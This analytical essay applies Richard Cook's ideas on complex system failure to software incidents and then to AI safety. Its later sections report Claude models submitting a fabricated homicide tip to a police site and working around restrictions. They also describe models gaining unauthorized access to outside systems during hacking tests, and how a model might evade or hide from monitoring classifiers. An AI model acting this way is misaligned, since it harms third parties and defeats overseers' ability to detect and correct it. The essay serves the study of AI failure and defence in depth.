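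In "Those Found Responsible Have Been Sacked" (2010), Cook and Christopher Nemeth examined why organizations keep blaming individuals for accidents. They argued that the label "human error" is useful to an organization even when it explains little, because it places the fault in one person and absolves everyone else. The label also reassures people after a disaster, since a system with one bad worker seems safer than one that could fail again for reasons nobody understands.

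Organizations can also protect themselves from bad news by deciding that an accident has nothing to do with them. *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006), by Cook and Woods, describes a case at a large plant that made high-technology products. A chemical fire broke out in a clean room during maintenance on a machine, and safety systems detected it, shut off the flow of chemicals and put it out. The company was effective by almost any standard, but its managers, safety officers and workers took a narrow view of the fire, which could have warned them of something worse. Cook and Woods argue that reviewers discount such warnings by focusing on differences, some real and some imagined, between the site of the incident and their own workplace.

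A single case cannot show how common this is, and some differences are good reasons to disregard an incident. For example, a plant that does not use the chemical that burned is at less risk of the same fire. The useful test is whether the difference would have interrupted the chain of events, as a different valve might have. A difference in the workers' nationality or reputation probably would not have interrupted it.

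Woods and Cook proposed a remedy in "Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error" (2002). Five steps concern how to investigate: look for second stories, escape hindsight bias, understand how people actually do the work, search for weaknesses in the system, and study how everyday practice creates safety. The other four are to look for patterns across cases, anticipate how change will produce new kinds of failure, use technology to support human expertise, and manage complexity through new forms of feedback.

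These are sensible aims, but resolving to avoid hindsight bias is much easier than avoiding it. Fischhoff concludes in his review that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier view might. Investigators could borrow from the Caplan study and give some reviewers the record only up to the decision in question, so that the outcome cannot bias them.

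### The STELLA workshop

Software engineers were receptive to these ideas. After Allspaw reprinted the treatise in 2010, Cook spoke at Velocity, a conference for people who run large websites, giving a talk named after the treatise in 2012 and one about resilience in 2013. Evidence from software came later, when Woods's laboratory at Ohio State formed a consortium with IBM, the online marketplace Etsy and the stock exchange operator IEX. Members of the laboratory spent weeks at the companies watching engineers deal with problems.

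In March 2017, about 20 people from the consortium held a two-day workshop in New York as a winter storm named Stella struck. The resulting report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, describes three incidents that engineers contained before they became full outages. Each company had chosen its own incident and had already held a postmortem, a meeting at which engineers review what happened.

In one case, an engineer tried and failed to build a single test server. The installation needed a newer version of Apache, the program that delivers web pages, so someone changed the automated instructions to install it. A default setting sent the new version to several hundred other servers, where Apache failed to start. The update spread in stages ten minutes apart, so the site lost capacity gradually while engineers worked out how many servers it could run without. Some of their monitoring tools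 also depended on Apache and stopped working. The site stayed up because the automatic updater was broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

At another company, a service that hundreds of teams used every day to build and test software stopped responding. Engineers removed faulty machines, restarted the service and raised a limit on the number of jobs, but the trouble returned. The problem was in a message server hosted by an outside supplier. The supplier's display showed the server as healthy, and the supplier told the engineers the same. They moved to a new message server anyway, and the service recovered. They would normally have made that change through the failing service itself, but they had a fallback method.

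In the remaining case, even simple commands on a main server took minutes. A program that collected logs had stalled, and messages were backing up behind it. The company had also installed software to record every command engineers typed, partly to help it review incidents later. Each command had to wait for the recorder to write to the blocked log, so the engineers' attempts to diagnose the problem made it worse. Stopping the log collector cleared the blockage.

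SNAFUcatchers found that all three incidents arose from interactions the engineers had not expected. The flaws had been present for weeks or months before minor events triggered them. Queues and spare machines absorbed the trouble at first but then ran out, much as a hospital's spare beds do in "Going Solid". Each incident also contained a "strange loop", in which part of a system depends on the function it provides, as when engineers need the testing service to repair it.

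These details match the treatise closely, especially the broken updaters, a latent failure that protected the site. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because SNAFUcatchers classify the incidents as complex system failures of the kind Cook described without considering what observations would have counted against that description. They also state that none of the incidents had a root cause, which is hard to reconcile with the testing service incident, where replacing one failing message server solved the problem.

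### Screens, mental models and "dark debt"

Engineers see running software only as text and graphs on a screen, and they act on it by typing or clicking. SNAFUcatchers call the boundary between the people above and the servers, code and networks below the "line of representation". Engineers have to infer what is happening below the line from what they see on the screen and from their own mental models, which are incomplete and soon go out of date. Cook and Woods previewed the idea in a 2017 conference talk, *Above the line, below the line*, and Cook developed it in a 2020 article of the same title.

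The healthy-looking message server shows why the line matters. The supplier's display and assurances were both misleading, and the engineers could not look at the server directly, so they inferred that it was failing from errors in their own logs, odd behavior in other message queues and a capacity problem at the supplier's data center. The idea also explains why engineers differ about what a system is doing, since each has learned about a different part of it. Investigators should therefore ask what a display showed at the time, as well as what was true. The line is less helpful for explaining why one incident is worse than another, because it is present in every interaction with software, including those that go well.

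One workshop participant suggested the name "dark debt" for flaws that nobody can recognize until an incident reveals them. The name is a play on "technical debt", a phrase that goes back to the programmer Ward Cunningham in 1992. Developers take on technical debt when they release imperfect code to save time. They know about it, can find it in the code, and can remove it by rewriting. According to SNAFUcatchers, dark debt exists mainly in the interactions between parts, so examining each part separately will not reveal it, and no specific countermeasure works against it. They list ten public failures that fit the description, including those at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and Delta Air Lines in 2016.

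They expect critics to reply that better design, code review and testing would prevent dark debt, and they answer that the companies had already used such methods. That shows that the methods miss some flaws, but not how many similar flaws they caught or how many more they could catch. They also claim that dark debt cannot be recognized beforehand, but their evidence shows only that nobody recognized it. In the Apache case, an engineer could have tested whether a change intended for one server would reach others. That test may seem obvious only in hindsight, but engineers can limit how far a new change spreads without foreseeing this particular flaw.

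### Choosing what to fix

The practical objection to Cook's view of root causes is that engineers cannot repair everything, so they have to choose what to fix, and some outages have a dominant fault. Suppose fault X takes a website down only if two other conditions are present, and each is present on 99 days in 100. Fault Y also needs two conditions, but each is present on only one day in 100. If the conditions are independent, X will cause an outage on about 98% of the days when it exists, and Y on only 0.01%. Neither fault is sufficient by itself, so Cook's argument (claim 7) applies equally to both. But an engineer who called X the root cause would be right for most practical purposes.

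Cook's defenders can reply that the fault that started an incident may not be the best thing to fix. In the logging case, engineers could repair the log collector or change the command recorder so that it never waits for a blocked log. The second repair would also protect against log failures with other causes. Settling on a cause early can also mislead engineers. Those at the testing service tried several plausible repairs before they suspected the message server.

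SNAFUcatchers report that pressure to produce a list of repairs sometimes cuts an analysis short. One company dealt with this by holding two meetings about ten days apart, one to understand the incident and the other to decide what to do. This is a good compromise because the company still chooses repairs, but only after it has had time to study the incident. Calling one cause the "root" does little harm if investigators mean that it is the one most worth fixing and have considered the alternatives, but it does more harm if they use the term to end the inquiry at the person who typed the command.

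Dropping the term does not guarantee a wider inquiry either. The companies' postmortems focused on code and rarely considered staffing, management or the pressure to release new features. SNAFUcatchers distinguish blame, which attributes an outcome to a source, from sanction, which is a penalty. They think many organizations that claim to hold "blameless" reviews only refrain from punishing people, and find even that difficult after a costly failure. This fits Caplan's finding that reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

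It remains unclear how often an outage has a dominant fault. The STELLA cases cannot show this, because the companies could choose any incident for a workshop about coping with complexity and had little reason to bring one with a simple explanation. Every incident had also been contained, so the cases cannot show how often engineers fail to contain one. Wrong-leg surgery and the ten public failures have the opposite bias, because they became well known for going badly.

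A review of failures alone also cannot show that latent flaws make failure more likely. Cook holds that such flaws are always present, so investigators should expect to find them after any accident, whether or not the flaws contributed to it. To tell which flaws are dangerous, researchers would need to inspect the same systems on ordinary days and compare the findings. They would also need a random sample of incidents, including unremarkable ones, and reviewers who did not know how each had ended.

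## How the treatise is used in AI safety, and where it may not apply

The engineers at the STELLA workshop ran ordinary software, which follows its code even when nobody expects the result. Some AI safety researchers apply similar ideas to systems that learn their behavior from data and can act on their own. Cook's treatise does not mention AI, and he died in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so other people have applied it to advanced AI. Some of them cite Cook, while others never name him but share much of his outlook because they worked with him or drew on the same safety research.

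### Contributing factors and research priorities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites the treatise only for the point that, when a complex system fails, asking how various factors contributed is more useful than looking for a root cause. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) also lists the treatise as reading on complex systems, although this does not show how much the treatise influenced the book.

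Hendrycks and Mazeika object to requiring every safety research project to show that it would directly prevent a particular failure, because this excludes work on conditions that make many failures more or less likely. Their examples of such conditions include the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams, incentives, competition and operators' fatigue from too many alarms. Following Leveson, they treat safety culture, the attitudes of a system's builders toward safety, as the most important factor to fix.

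Hendrycks and Mazeika take Cook's argument well beyond its original use. Cook was explaining accidents that had already happened, whereas they want to choose research that will prevent a future one. Even if every accident has many contributing factors, working on any one of them is not necessarily a good use of a researcher's time. A list of factors does not show which matter most, and researchers can connect almost any project to one of them. They should still have to explain how a project would help, even if it would help only indirectly.

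Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide safety research into four areas, which they think can together provide defense in depth. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, monitoring detects hazards, alignment makes the models less hazardous, and systemic safety deals with the organizations and society around the models. Someone who wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe should ask where the next researcher would reduce it most, whereas investors diversify to reduce the variance of their returns. Spreading researchers across the areas is right if each area has diminishing returns, but it could be wrong if work in an area helps only once it is mature.

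Competition can also limit what an emphasis on safety culture achieves. A company that delays a release to investigate a warning may lose customers to one that doesn't. Hendrycks and Mazeika recognize competition as a contributing factor, but a company may need outside rules to maintain good attitudes toward safety.

### Leveson's alternative

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach similar conclusions about causes without citing Cook. AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a model classifies things. They argue that a model's scores for accuracy, bias or alignment describe only one component, while safety depends on the whole system in which people use the model. They favor Leveson's STAMP and criticize the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failure is random.

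In practice, Kroll and colleagues differ from Cook mainly on new safeguards. Cook expects remedies introduced after an accident to add complexity and coupling (claim 15). They reply that added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and check them against it. Like Leveson, they would rather eliminate a hazard by redesign, which reduces both risk and complexity. Their advice gives engineers more guidance than Cook's warning does, but it is harder to follow for AI, because developers train a model on examples instead of specifying its behavior step by step. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP needs to change to deal with this.

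Site reliability engineering, a discipline described by engineers at Google, provides an example of a large software organization binding itself in advance. Managers agree how much downtime a service may have, and if it exceeds that "error budget", engineers can delay new features. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. An AI company could set a similar limit on unauthorized actions by its models. But downtime hurts the company, while many harms from AI fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

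They also argue that people knew about the hazards behind many famous disasters beforehand and failed to act. Cook would suspect hindsight bias, but some of their cases involve warnings recorded before the disaster, which hindsight could not have created. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed it. To judge how well such warnings predict disasters, however, a researcher would also have to count the warnings that no disaster followed.

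Hendrycks and Mazeika start from a focus on existential risk. Kroll and colleagues reject that focus and want AI safety to concentrate on harms that are already happening. Both groups regard safety as a property of the whole system, so that idea alone does not determine which harms deserve the most attention.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

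In one test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted an invented tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

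Anthropic did not analyze the incident in Cook's terms, but someone who applied them to the published facts would find at least these contributors:

- The task sent the model to pages that nobody had chosen for the purpose.
- The test ran on the live internet, where a mistake could affect real people.
- The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports.
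- The model invented information instead of leaving the form alone.
- The police website accepted tips from the public, as it has to.
- Anthropic's monitoring did not stop the submission or bring it to light quickly.

As with the Eastern Air Lines engines, some of these contributors are more worth fixing than others. A rule against sending tips to the police would have prevented little besides this incident, while letting the model read live pages but not submit anything would have prevented any false submission. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. Leveson recommends broad barriers like this one, and Cook's objection to narrow remedies does not apply to it.

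Listing many contributors to a failure can also understate the model's part in it. A person would not need a rule against inventing evidence about a murder. Fortune reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviors as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This tendency appeared across different websites and tasks, so it is closer to one of Reason's general failure types than to a chance trigger. Anthropic said it was changing its training to reduce the behavior.

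### Failures that nobody survives

The false tip did little damage, and Anthropic could learn from it. Cook thinks people need experience with such failures to recognize where safe performance starts to break down (claim 18), but nobody can learn from an accident that leaves no survivors.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe this difference in "nines of reliability". An operation that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. For most technologies, some number of nines is good enough, but even one existential catastrophe is too many. If the probability of such a catastrophe is one in 1,000 each year, the average wait is about 1,000 years, and another nine extends this to about 10,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore see value in adding nines long after an ordinary business would stop.

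A defender of Cook can reply that people also learn from small failures and near misses. Hospitals and software companies learned a great deal from these, and AI companies can do the same. Kroll and colleagues want organizations to rehearse failures and build systems that can survive them. One of their methods is the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons.

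This reply works only if small failures have the same causes as large ones. Cook warned that new technology can replace frequent small failures with rare, much larger ones (claim 14). A good record also takes a long time to build. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials must resemble the conditions that matter, and a more capable model with more authority might behave differently from the one tested.

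### Models that work around their defenses

The latent failures Cook describes usually combine by chance or in the course of ordinary work. A model that keeps trying to complete a blocked task may instead search for a gap, so it matters less that gaps are rare. If there are 300 possible ways around a restriction, each with an independent 1% chance of being open, a model that tries them all has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is open.

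When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Ordinary use has more protections, so the 21% rate is weak evidence of how often customers would see such behavior.

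Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The mistake looks like a typical latent failure, which led the models to act on false information, but it explains only part of what happened. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Anthropic also found that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

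People also work around defenses. Hospital staff hid free beds from one another, and the operators at Chernobyl removed safeguards. Security engineers routinely plan for people who search for weaknesses, and one of their basic methods is to limit the number of attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is important because it prevents further attempts, which in the example above raise the model's chance of success from 1% to 95%.

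This reply works for models that are merely persistent. It is weaker for a model that can recognize the classifier and avoid it, or hide the evidence afterwards. Investigators would then miss the incidents they most needed to study, and Cook's methods depend on an accurate record of what happened.

### When agents replace the people who adapt

Cook gives practitioners most of the credit for keeping systems safe (claims 12 and 17), but some engineers now want AI agents to do part of this work. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by the entrepreneur Boris Tane to make agents the first responders to software outages, fixing what they can and calling a person only when they meet something new. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. The danger is that agents may not recognize when an outage is beyond their ability, and may make it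 worse by trying to fix it. The engineers who eventually join would then have to understand both the original problem and the agents' changes, and might also have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs.

Aviation offers some support for this prediction. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, presents Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes overrode the crew's attempts to recover, or hid a fault in another automated system. Sometimes one system compensated for another until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder for the crew to recover from. Crews played a central part in resolving these problems by reconfiguring the automation. These cases show that people can still be essential after automation has taken over much of the work, but they cannot show how often automation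 prevented an accident, because the sample consists of flights on which something went wrong.

Those people may also be less prepared. *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed's talk on managing software incidents, takes up psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while depriving them of the practice they need to handle them. In one of Reed's examples, engineers asked an AI to translate part of a program from Java into Go during an incident. They knew little Go and could not easily review the result, which had no automated tests. The new code caused a second incident. Reed estimates that this made the original incident two to three times longer, but admits that nobody can prove it.

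Reed also cites a study of nurses using AI predictions, by a team that included Woods. The nurses performed 53% to 67% better than without the AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If every prediction were one of these two kinds, and its effect were the midpoint of the range, the AI would have to be right about 64% of the time for the nurses to break even on average. Even an AI that met that threshold could do serious harm when it was wrong.

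One reply is that agents can adapt too, sometimes faster than people. In an outage that spreads within seconds, an agent might contain the damage before an engineer reads the alert. That could be a large benefit, and Cook's evidence from hospitals cannot rule it out. Using agents also does not require companies to let human skills decay. Reed recommends that engineers rehearse failures, and asks people who use AI during an incident to tell whoever is coordinating the response. Woods wants designers to test how well people and agents coordinate when something disrupts their work. These measures take time away from other work, so a company that adopts agents mainly to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for them.

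### Defenses with a shared weakness

AI companies can also add more automatic defenses, such as training, filters, monitors and restricted permissions. As with the aircraft's three engines, the benefit depends on how independently they fail. Suppose that four defenses each miss one dangerous case in 100. If they are fully independent, all four will miss the same case with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

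or one in 100 million. Now suppose that one case in 1,000 has a feature that defeats all four. The probability that every defense fails rises to slightly more than 0.001, or about one in 1,000. That is roughly 100,000 times higher, and a fifth defense with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

Testing each defense separately would barely reveal the shared weakness, which would raise each one's measured miss rate from 1% to only about 1.1%. A tester has to run all four on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

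Rayo and colleagues found the same kind of problem in aviation, where hidden connections could make supposedly redundant systems behave like a single point of failure. Similarly, the four Claude incidents that began with a configuration mistake all occurred in evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company came across that set while preparing material for METR, an independent nonprofit evaluator, and found the fourth incident there.

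Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, but an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI it reviews, and finding known incidents is a limited test of whether the search can find new ones.

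Cook never claimed that defenses fail independently, so the calculation does not refute him. But it gives companies a reason to choose defenses that work in different ways instead of adding more of the same kind. A block on all outgoing network traffic, for example, does not depend on a model's judgment, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as an AI monitor. But if engineers use the same mistaken network map to set up the block and the monitor, both could fail together.
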